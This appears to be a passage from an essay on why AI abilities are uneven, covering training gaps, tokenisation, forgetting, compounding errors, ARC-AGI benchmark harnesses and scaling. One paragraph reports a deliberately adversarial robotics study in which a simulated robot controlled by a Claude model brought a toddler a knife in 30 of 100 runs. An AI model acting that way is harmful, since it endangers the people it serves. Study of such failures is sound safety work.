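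A different objection is that models have failed easy questions whose answers a program could easily check. In a talk recorded in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy recalls that models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry". He also describes asking Claude Opus 4.7, which could restructure a program of 100,000 lines, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. It told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

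He argues that models become strong only at tasks that are verifiable and that "labs care" about. Companies build practice problems for coding because coding is valuable, and few would build them for trips to the car wash. This is probably true, but it can explain almost any result after the fact, because one can always say that a company did not care about whatever its model does badly. To test it, someone would have to know what the companies trained on before seeing the scores.

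### What the training data left out

Researchers outside the companies rarely know what a large model was trained on, but they can train a small model and control all of its training data. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) took this approach with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order.

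Bhatia invented a language of 17 tokens: one for each of the fifteen tiles, one for the empty square, and a full stop to mark a solved puzzle. Each sentence lists the starting board in 16 tokens, then the tile that moves at each step, then the full stop. He generated a million random boards, solved them all with an ordinary algorithm, and trained a new network to predict the next token in the solutions. The network had the same basic design as the one behind ChatGPT but had never seen any human language.

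The system solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the algorithm would have made. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion possible boards and the training set covered about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from finished. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. Given a finished board, it should have produced the full stop at once, but it again made several moves and failed. It had given its first mistakes a probability of more than 97 per cent, so its confidence did not signal that it was wrong.

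The network's accuracy was uneven because of how the boards were chosen. A random board is nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. The network was almost perfect on the kinds of board it had often started from, but its accuracy fell steeply on easier ones.

Every solution in the network's training data passed through a board one move from finished, so the network had trained on the last move a million times. But that move always came after a series of others, and the nearly finished board never appeared as the starting position. A person who had solved a few puzzles would see at once that starting from that board is the same as reaching it after other moves.

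The experiment shows that a gap in the training data can produce a system that does hard tasks and fails easy ones. It can't show that such gaps cause the failures of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, which were trained on far more varied material. Bhatia's network had no other puzzles or other data from which to learn what "finished" means.

Chess is the best-known example for large models. Karpathy says that GPT-4 was much better at chess than GPT-3.5 because its pretraining data included a huge amount of chess, and that many people had assumed the improvement was part of a general advance. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, confirms that the data included chess games, limited to those between players rated 1800 or higher, a strong club standard. The paper does not compare GPT-4 with a version trained without those games, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the improvement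 they caused.

The car-wash answer may have a similar origin. Most writing about 50-metre trips probably favours walking, and very little of it covers a trip where the car has to come along.

Missing data is a less convincing explanation for poor taste, because there is so much writing about Auden and there are so many well-designed charts. Models can also succeed without training on the task itself. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis although it had no existing proof to learn from, and Fable 5.2 improved at robot tasks that Anthropic had never trained it on. Success depends on whether the training material contains methods that the model can recombine, which is much harder to determine than whether it contains the answer.

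### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but had great difficulty matching a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is recent. On this account, people find seeing easy only because their brains are so good at it.

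Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that the human genome is far too small to specify a brain's connections. Its three billion letters come to about 750 megabytes, while the synapses may store 60 to 600 terabytes. Evolution must therefore have worked on the brain's layout, its instincts and its methods of learning, and each person still has to learn the rest. Erdil expects these inherited methods to be best for skills that are both old and important for survival. Communication is old, but he thinks there was little benefit in being good at it when the rest of the species was bad at it.

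Erdil suggests judging how strongly evolution has shaped a skill by how much people differ in it. Nearly everyone walks about equally well, which suggests that walking is highly tuned, while the best mathematicians are vastly more productive than ordinary ones. By this reasoning, machines should first take over the skills in which people differ most. In December 2024 he listed mathematics, software engineering, and arts such as writing novels among the early ones, and expected plumbers and surgeons to be much safer from automation.

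The contrast is still easy to find. On 3 December 2026, thirteen days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, *Popular Science* reported that robots had made progress on folding a single towel (DeGeurin (2026), *Robots are finally folding towels*). *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) pointed out in April that no robot could go into an unfamiliar kitchen, separate an egg and make an omelette. *KidVis* (2026) found that models did much worse than people on ten kinds of simple visual task, which draw on abilities children normally have by age six or seven. The models it tested were older than any of the leading ones of late 2026.

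None of this establishes Moravec's paradox as a general rule. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested it, since a test would need a fair sample of all tasks. Measuring the brightness of an image is easy for both people and machines, and predicting share prices is hard for both. Researchers ignore such tasks because they are trivial or hopeless. They concentrate on tasks that only people or only machines do well. Among those tasks, the ones that are easy for people are always hard for machines, even if this isn't true of tasks in general.

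The essay also gives counterexamples. Object recognition was a standard example of a hard task for machines until about 2012, when neural networks running on GPUs suddenly became good at it. Driving requires quick perception and control in an open world, and the essay describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. If old skills are intrinsically hard to reproduce, these successes need a separate explanation.

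The amount of available data would explain both the failures and the successes. People have put huge numbers of labelled pictures and written documents online, but they have not recorded how their fingers move when they fold towels. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) cites two experiments in which GPT-6 Astra beat models built specially to control robots at handling objects. If movement required its own highly evolved machinery, a general model should have had little chance against the specialists. However, outsiders can hardly measure how either kind of model compares with people, because the evidence about general-purpose robots comes mostly from test facilities and demonstration videos, as Newman (2026) complains in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

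Erdil's predictions about mathematics and software have held up well, but they don't show that evolution is the reason, because both fields also have checkable answers and plentiful data. Novels are a better test. They are recent in evolutionary terms and plentiful as data, but no program can check whether one is good. If Erdil is right, models should write novels well early on, whereas if progress depends on checkable answers, novels should lag. Mollick's trial slightly favours the explanation based on checking, though the short film he thought equal to an expert's work supports Erdil's explanation.

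*The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like A Child* (2025) proposes another reason for the same contrast. Children learn simple skills first and build complex ones on top of them. A language model acquires complex skills without that base, so those skills may fail when circumstances change. This explanation fits Bhatia's network, which learned hard boards without starting from easy ones. But the argument depends on machines needing the same foundations as people, and the paper concedes that high-level reasoning might be possible without them.

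### How text and images reach the network

The trouble with "strawberry" has a simpler explanation. Before a language model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts the text into pieces. The usual tokeniser builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly joining the most common pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text, until it has perhaps 100,000 pieces. Common words end up as single pieces, and rarer ones are split into a few.

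A network might receive "strawberry" as three numbers, one each for "str", "aw" and "berry". These numbers do not show that "berry" contains two r's, so the network has to learn the spelling of each piece from other evidence, such as texts in which people spell words out. A person would have a similar difficulty counting the letters of a word after hearing it in an unfamiliar language.

If models miscount letters because they read text in pieces, they should do much better when the letters are separated, as in "s t r a w b e r r y", which can be tested. Reading text in pieces doesn't make miscounting inevitable, though. A model can write a word out letter by letter before it counts, and Karpathy believes that newer models no longer miscount the letters even though they still read text in pieces.

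Images go through a similar process. A common design cuts a picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and converts each square into one list of numbers, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 pieces. If the conversion loses a fine detail, later reasoning cannot recover it. Telling whether two thin lines touch may depend on a few pixels at the edge of a square, while identifying the animal in a picture depends on thousands.

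*BabyVision* (2026) compares models with children aged 3 to 12 on visual skills that people develop before language, and contrasts those skills with expert exams that include pictures. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8 per cent on one such exam, MMMU. Some of that success may depend little on vision, because in an earlier test models could score 42.9 per cent on MMMU without the pictures.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues gave five recent Claude models the same six everyday scenarios in two forms, first as written descriptions and then from the point of view of a simulated robot that the model controlled. The models nearly always acted safely and honestly in the written versions, but as robots they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary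 use. But a model that avoided the danger in writing evidently had the relevant knowledge, so it must have lost track of something when it had to see and act.

Input format can't explain Bhatia's result, because each tile had its own token and the network received a perfect description of every board. It doesn't explain the car-wash answer either, since the question was plain text and answering it didn't depend on making out individual letters or pixels.

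### Why fixed parameters forget

A model's parameters do not change while people use it, so when a conversation ends or becomes too long for the model's input, the model loses whatever the harness has not saved.

Companies could let the parameters change during use, but further training tends to damage old skills. For example, suppose a tiny network outputs *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with both weights starting at 1. On task A the inputs are (1, 1) and the right output is 2, so the network is correct. On task B the inputs are (1, 0) and the right output is 3. Training on task B alone raises *w*₁ to 3 and leaves *w*₂ at 1, so the network now outputs 4 on task A.

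Training on task B alone changes only *w*₁, because the other input is zero. It raises *w*₁ to 3, and the network gets B right. But its output on A is now 3 + 1, or 4, so it no longer gets A right. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and training on A and B together would have found them.

Training a large network on something new can weaken its existing skills, because each skill depends on parameters that other skills also use. Developers can counter this by mixing old material into the new training, much as OpenAI Five kept playing against its older versions. But for a large language model, this requires a costly training run and retesting everything it could do before, so a company can't do it every time a manager corrects one of the model's charts.

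People seem to avoid most of this forgetting, and some researchers think AGI would have to learn continually as they do. Notes can partly substitute for this kind of learning. A note can record that a client dislikes red, but the feel for design that a person acquires over a hundred charts is much harder to write down.

Fixed parameters are a poor explanation for mistakes within a single short task. Fable 5.1 had Epoch AI's example graphics in its input when it made its cluttered chart, so better storage alone would not have helped.

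### When small errors accumulate

A model can also fail at long tasks even when it is reliable at each step. If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability *r*, the whole task succeeds with probability *r*ⁿ. A model that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps and almost no chance of completing 1,000.

A model is much more reliable if it can find and repair its own errors. If it gets one step in 100 wrong but catches and repairs 90 per cent of those errors in time, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, so its effective reliability is 99.9 per cent per step.

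| Steps | 99% reliable, no repairs | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 99% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

Lean makes this kind of repair easy. If the model had had only one attempt at each of the 17 million lines in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting them all right would have been about one in 10⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. But Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can try again using only more time and electricity. A test suite does the same for software, though less thoroughly, because it can miss errors that no test covers.

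A model can repair an error only if it detects the error and can undo it. In Epoch AI's experiment, GPT-6 Astra did not detect that its own setting had caused the missing answers, so every later step built on the mistake. A robot may detect that it has dropped an egg but be unable to undo the damage. In both cases, the original, pessimistic calculation is roughly correct.

Even so, accumulated error often does not explain the failures. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four language models the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three version of Bhatia's puzzle, and did not let them write code. When a separate program listed the legal moves at every turn, no model solved any puzzle. The models could not make an illegal move, and they could undo any bad one by sliding the tile back, so their trouble must have been in choosing moves that led toward the solution. In other trials, feedback about errors helped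 some models, but many of their solutions were long and roundabout.

Those models date from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since become efficient at unfamiliar puzzle games. The Remote Labor Index gives newer evidence against the idea that errors simply accumulate with each step. If they did, we would expect agents to do at least somewhat worse on projects that took professionals longer, but those projects were no harder for them. Hours of human work are only a rough guide to the number of steps a model needs, though.

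### Matching causes to weaknesses

The causes overlap, and companies reveal too little about their training for anyone to separate them fully. But for some weaknesses, one explanation fits much better than the others, and an experiment could prove it wrong.

| Weakness | Most likely cause | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dull courses and cluttered charts | no reliable automatic check on taste | more examples cure the problem without better marking |
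| Failing an easy version of a hard task | gaps in the training data | adding easy cases makes no difference |
| Clumsy robots | little recorded movement and slow practice | robots stay clumsy after abundant practice |
| Miscounted letters | text arrives in pieces | models still miscount when letters arrive separately |
| No lasting improvement on the job | fixed parameters | models with regularly updated parameters improve no faster |
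| Long projects that go wrong | errors that the model misses or can't undo | success does not fall as the number of steps rises |

The entry for robots is the least certain. Evolution and a shortage of data would each explain why machines are clumsy now, but the two explanations imply different results from more practice. If a shortage of data is the cause, a network with as much varied experience of movement as language models have of text should approach human skill. If that network still needed thousands of times more practice than a child to learn each new movement, that would suggest that people inherit a better way of learning. The network might still end up just as skilled, since AlphaGo Zero also needed far more games than any person and went on to play better than all of them.

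To find out why a model has poor taste in chart design, a company could train two copies on the same material, one using grades from expert designers and the other using grades from another AI. If only the first copy's charts improved, the quality of the grading would be the obstacle. If neither improved, the designers might have graded too few examples, or the model might be unable to see what makes a chart cluttered. Describing the same chart to the model as a written list of elements would help distinguish between these two explanations.

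## Do the weak spots close, and what closes them?

Some weak spots close within months. The best record comes from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, looks for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI systems can't, and designs a new version once the systems catch up. Scores on the series therefore show how long certain weaknesses lasted, though not how many others remain.

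### What the three versions test

In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules take several steps or interact with one another. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

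ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Anyone can play 25 of the games, which have 183 levels in total according to *Schema* (2026). The foundation keeps the other 110 hidden and deliberately made them harder than the public games and different from them.

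The first two versions are scored by the percentage of correct answers, but ARC-AGI-3 also takes account of how many actions the player needed. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished a level, and a system finished it in *a* actions, then

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

with a small bonus for beating the human figure and zero for an unfinished level. Thinking is free, since only actions in the game count. A system that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 per cent. At five times as many it would get 4 per cent, and the testers stop the attempt there. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A system that finished only the first two levels, with twice the human number of actions, would score 5 per cent on that game.

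A score of 25 per cent can therefore come from a system that finished every level of every game. The foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the test logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

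### From March to November 2026

The four leading models that the foundation tested at launch all scored 0.5 per cent or less on the hidden games. The table shows later scores. Most come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three in the "standard" column come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
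| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | not run |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not run |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not run |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | not run |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's rise from 7.8 to 99.9 per cent in two months compares scores from different harnesses, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

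### What each harness remembers

Playing an unfamiliar game means forming a theory, testing it and remembering the result. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames.

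OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's private reasoning from move to move, and another, called compaction, to summarise the older part of the record instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this score with Opus 5's 30.2 per cent, but Opus 5 had played the hidden games, which are harder.

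In a reply that The Decoder added to its article, Chollet said that general settings open to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark is not. The foundation had evidence for the second claim. Before launch, researchers who had seen three of the public games built harnesses for them, and the foundation tested these on the rest. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0 in another game. Since September, ARC Prize has published results for both its standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which has the two features OpenAI asked for.

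GPT-6 Astra played with both at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, extra thinking made almost no difference. Without it, going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score, presumably because the model had to reconstruct so much each time. Astra could evidently reason well enough to win these games, but in the standard harness it lacked access to its own earlier conclusions. The odd result in the top row fits this too. A model with its private reasoning switched off may think in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while a model on low effort thinks a little in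 private and loses that reasoning. Nobody has tested that explanation.

Constantin's title overstates the case, though. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and scored only 38.3 per cent on easier games, so most of the difference between that score and 99.9 per cent must be due to the model.

It isn't obvious which column is the fairer comparison with people. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier, and in that respect the adapter is closer to their situation. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it expects a future AGI to manage with whatever notes it chooses to write. This is reasonable to measure, since an agent on a long job also has to judge what will matter later. The leading models also still differ on the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score with the adapter but is eleven points behind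 Fable 5.2 without it.

### How the early models failed, and what Astra did

In May, when the best models still scored below 1 per cent, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common kinds of failure.

The most frequent failure was identifying what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, Opus had learned by its fourth move that one key turned a bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to paint the picture shown in the corner. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its moves.

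The third failure was winning a level without understanding why. Opus played another game on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, but the first level was easy enough to win anyway, in 37 moves. The next level required pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle early on a theory, often a wrong one, and act on it, while GPT-5.5 more often hit on the right idea and then dropped it. In a game of mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize describes this as a failure to compress observations into one theory. OpenAI's findings in July raise a simpler possibility, that a model that loses its reasoning after every move will keep reopening questions it has already settled. That wouldn't explain why Opus clung to wrong theories. The analysis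 is also limited because coding agents did the first reading of the logs before a person checked it, and because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from special runs in which it had to explain itself.

GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a small set of rules and wrote its notes in its own shorthand. One line, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed three changes it planned to make to a puzzle's moving parts, in order. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it run code. For a maze full of guards, it wrote programs to find a route, handle combat and predict where the patrols would go, and another to compare those predictions with what appeared on the screen. A similar check would have shown Opus that its theory about teleporting was wrong.

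Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person does, although the foundation had expected AI systems to need far more moves than people even in games they eventually won. With the adapter, Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. But its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while the human testers cost about $13 per game they attempted.

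### How much of this is hardware?

Companies don't publish the size of their best models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hardware from everything else. Two comparisons help a little. The first is between models that do equally well on the older tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
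| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |

Inkling 2 Small and Sonnet 5.5 are almost level at grid puzzles, but one of them can barely play the games. So skill at finding a rule from a few examples is not enough for finding one by experiment. We can't tell whether the games need a bigger network, because ARC Prize's list doesn't give the harness for each score, and a model that lost its reasoning after every move might play this badly at any size.

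The second comparison suggests that size isn't the only factor. The foundation also runs an annual contest in which entries must work without internet access, so they can't use the companies' models. The 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen won in 2026 with 91.25 per cent, according to both Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal also reports that a team called Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 per cent.

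*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that did about as well, with 87.22 and 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboards. It had four small GPUs for twelve hours for the puzzles, and one workstation GPU for nine hours for the games. It used an open model with 176 billion parameters, which would fill 352 gigabytes at 16 bits each. To shrink the model, Frieder removed some of the network's experts and stored the rest at three bits per parameter. At that precision, even the full model would take up only about 66 gigabytes. The agents that played the games kept files of the rules they had confirmed, the ideas they had ruled out and any scripts worth reusing, but the model's parameters didn't change during play.

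Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6 per cent and Frieder's system scored 75.56 per cent, but on different sets of games. Frieder also built his system for this contest, and Chollet doesn't want to count that kind of tailoring as general ability. Even so, a compressed open model on one GPU beat GPT-6 Astra's score in the standard harness. For these games, good record-keeping seems to help more than a lot of extra hardware during play.

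Hardware also contributes earlier, because somebody had to train the open model on a large cluster before Frieder could shrink it. Some entries do without such a model and use less computing. Faisal mentions a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, higher than the 2025 winner's score. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network. Their program scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles, running for 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor.

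The same pattern appears over time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Two years later Inkling 2 Mini, which its makers market as a small model, scored 84.5 per cent.

Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that let developers get the same result with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates it at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. The largest data centres have been growing more slowly than that. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything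 else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that were the best in the world when they came out. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. A large cluster may therefore do more to close a weak spot by letting people try a thousand ideas than by training one enormous network.

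### Did the developers train for the test?

For the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the answer is almost certainly yes, to some extent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that, according to OpenAI, the training data for the December 2024 version of o3 included 75 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Later the foundation gave Gemini 3 Deep Think puzzles in which numbers stood for colours. It didn't name the test or explain the code, yet the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

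Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this. A company can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. If the invented puzzles cover the range of possible rules densely enough, a hidden puzzle is no longer very new to the model. The foundation thinks something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes another route: a startup called Poetiq reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 by improving the software around somebody else's model.

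ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to train for because the hidden games differ from the public ones. But companies can make their own video games to train on, and games suit reinforcement learning well. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI did this before September. There is some evidence that the skill extends beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game that came out after the model's training data ended. And if a company did train a model on thousands of unfamiliar games, the model might well have learned to explore, which would be useful elsewhere.

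We can find out by looking at work that nobody has trained AI systems to do. GPT-6 Astra's work still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff in the same months that AI systems beat ARC-AGI-3, and scores on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects have risen far more slowly than scores on ARC-AGI-3's games. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says is due in early 2027 and will be about inventing new ideas, will offer another chance to check. The first scores on it will be more informative than later ones, because companies will have had the least time to prepare.

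### Gaps that close slowly

ARC-AGI-1 was itself one of these weak spots. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024, although training runs had grown enormously in between. A new method, in which models reason at length before they answer, closed the gap. Models without it still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So a weakness that survives a lot of scaling can disappear once someone finds the right technique, and this is hard to predict from earlier scores. AI systems took about five years to pass 85 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI, at most fifteen months on the second, and under six months on the third.

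Lasting learning looks like a gap of this kind that is still open. Astra remembers what it worked out earlier in a game, but the benchmark doesn't require it to get better at games in general by playing them. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tests for that by giving a model a long series of tasks, letting it store what it learns, and comparing it with a copy whose memory has been wiped. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro spent 37 per cent less than the wiped copy on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it had met before, and 13 per cent less on ARC-AGI-3 games it had met before. It saved nothing on new puzzles and games, so it had remembered particular tasks without getting better at puzzles or games in general. On these harder tests, the experiment covered only one model and simple ways of storing experience, so it doesn't rule out better ones.

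Other weaknesses have held out against training aimed directly at them, such as KataGo's trouble with ring attacks and robots' trouble with towels.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low, which is a reason to doubt predictions that the weak spots will last. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd checked eighteen months of forecasts and found that professional forecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too low, and only company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would reach 32 per cent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 per cent by September. However, most forecasts that can be scored are about benchmarks or sums of money, and progress on these may be faster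 than on things that are harder to measure.

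## Is general intelligence more of the same, or is something still missing?

Forecasters who were too cautious about benchmarks could still be right that today's methods will stop short of AGI. The uneven profile invites an argument for that view:

1. The machines already match or exceed a human brain in raw capacity.
2. They still do badly at things that people find easy.
3. So whatever is missing, it isn't hardware.

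### Does the argument from hardware work?

The first step is probably true of speed, since a large training run seems to involve at least as much arithmetic as thirty years of brain activity, but it is false of adjustable connections, because a brain has far more of them. Anyone who thinks connections matter more than speed can therefore still argue that the hardware is inadequate.

The second step is still true in December 2026. Robots' trouble with towels and the office work that Hong tested show this, although the list of such weaknesses keeps changing.

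The problem is the move to the third step. Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough with the right software. With worse software the same task can take far more, so a machine with enough capacity in principle can still fall short in practice. For example, a naive method of sorting a million items compares every pair, which takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a good method needs about 20 million. A computer that makes a billion comparisons a second takes over eight minutes with the first method and a fiftieth of a second with the second. If the job has to finish within a second, the owner of a computer running the naive method can find a better method or buy a computer 500 times as fast. The failure to finish in time therefore doesn't show whether the hardware or the software was inadequate.

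Faster hardware alone probably won't fix some weaknesses. It doesn't supply data on how fingers fold a towel or make a model's parameters change after training. Frieder's contest entry played the ARC-AGI-3 games well on a single GPU, so good methods can sometimes replace a lot of hardware. The argument makes it plausible that better methods could produce a general system on existing machines. It doesn't show that bigger machines would fail to produce one, or that only one thing is missing.

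Plentiful hardware also makes it easier to look for whatever is missing. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, thirty years of a brain's computation come to about 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of NVIDIA's GB300 processors could do that much in a little over nine days, and Colossus 2 has hundreds of thousands of chips of that generation. If a better way of learning exists and needs no more computation than a person does, a company with a site like that could test hundreds of candidate methods at once.

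### Scale and steady improvement

Other people have drawn the opposite lesson from hardware, that abilities arrive when computation becomes cheap enough. Decades ago, Hans Moravec extrapolated the falling price of computation and predicted that the first systems, somewhat below human level, would appear in the 2020s. Gwern Branwen judged in 2020 that such forecasts were holding up. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* responded to GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and could learn tasks from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to.

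The hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple units and simple learning methods applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Gwern also suggests how this could work. A big network contains a huge number of possible smaller models, and training strengthens whichever of them predict well. For example, there are a million possible additions of two numbers below 1,000, and a network that has seen only a few of them can do well by memorising the answers. As it sees more, the table of answers becomes too large to store, and a part of the network that actually does the addition predicts better and takes up less room. Gwern thinks the same thing happens with procedures themselves, so that when the training text contains enough different ones, the most compact solution is a general way of learning them.

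One of Gwern's examples comes from CoinRun, a video game with an unlimited supply of levels. Programs trained on a few hundred levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, but programs trained on thousands began to handle levels they had never seen. On this view, a program has weak spots where it has too little data, or too small a network, to learn the general procedure instead of separate cases. Bhatia's puzzle network, which solved scrambled boards but failed on nearly finished ones, would be an example of too little data.

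Gwern anticipated models trained with 100 to 1,000 times the computation of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 320 times as much, and Grok 4's used about 1,600 times as much. The systems of 2026 can do far more than GPT-3, as the scaling hypothesis led Gwern to expect. Gwern also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to set off an arms race, which proved wrong. When GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a claim about how people will one day look back on the moment, and that nobody had tested Astra against a measure of AGI and found that it passed.

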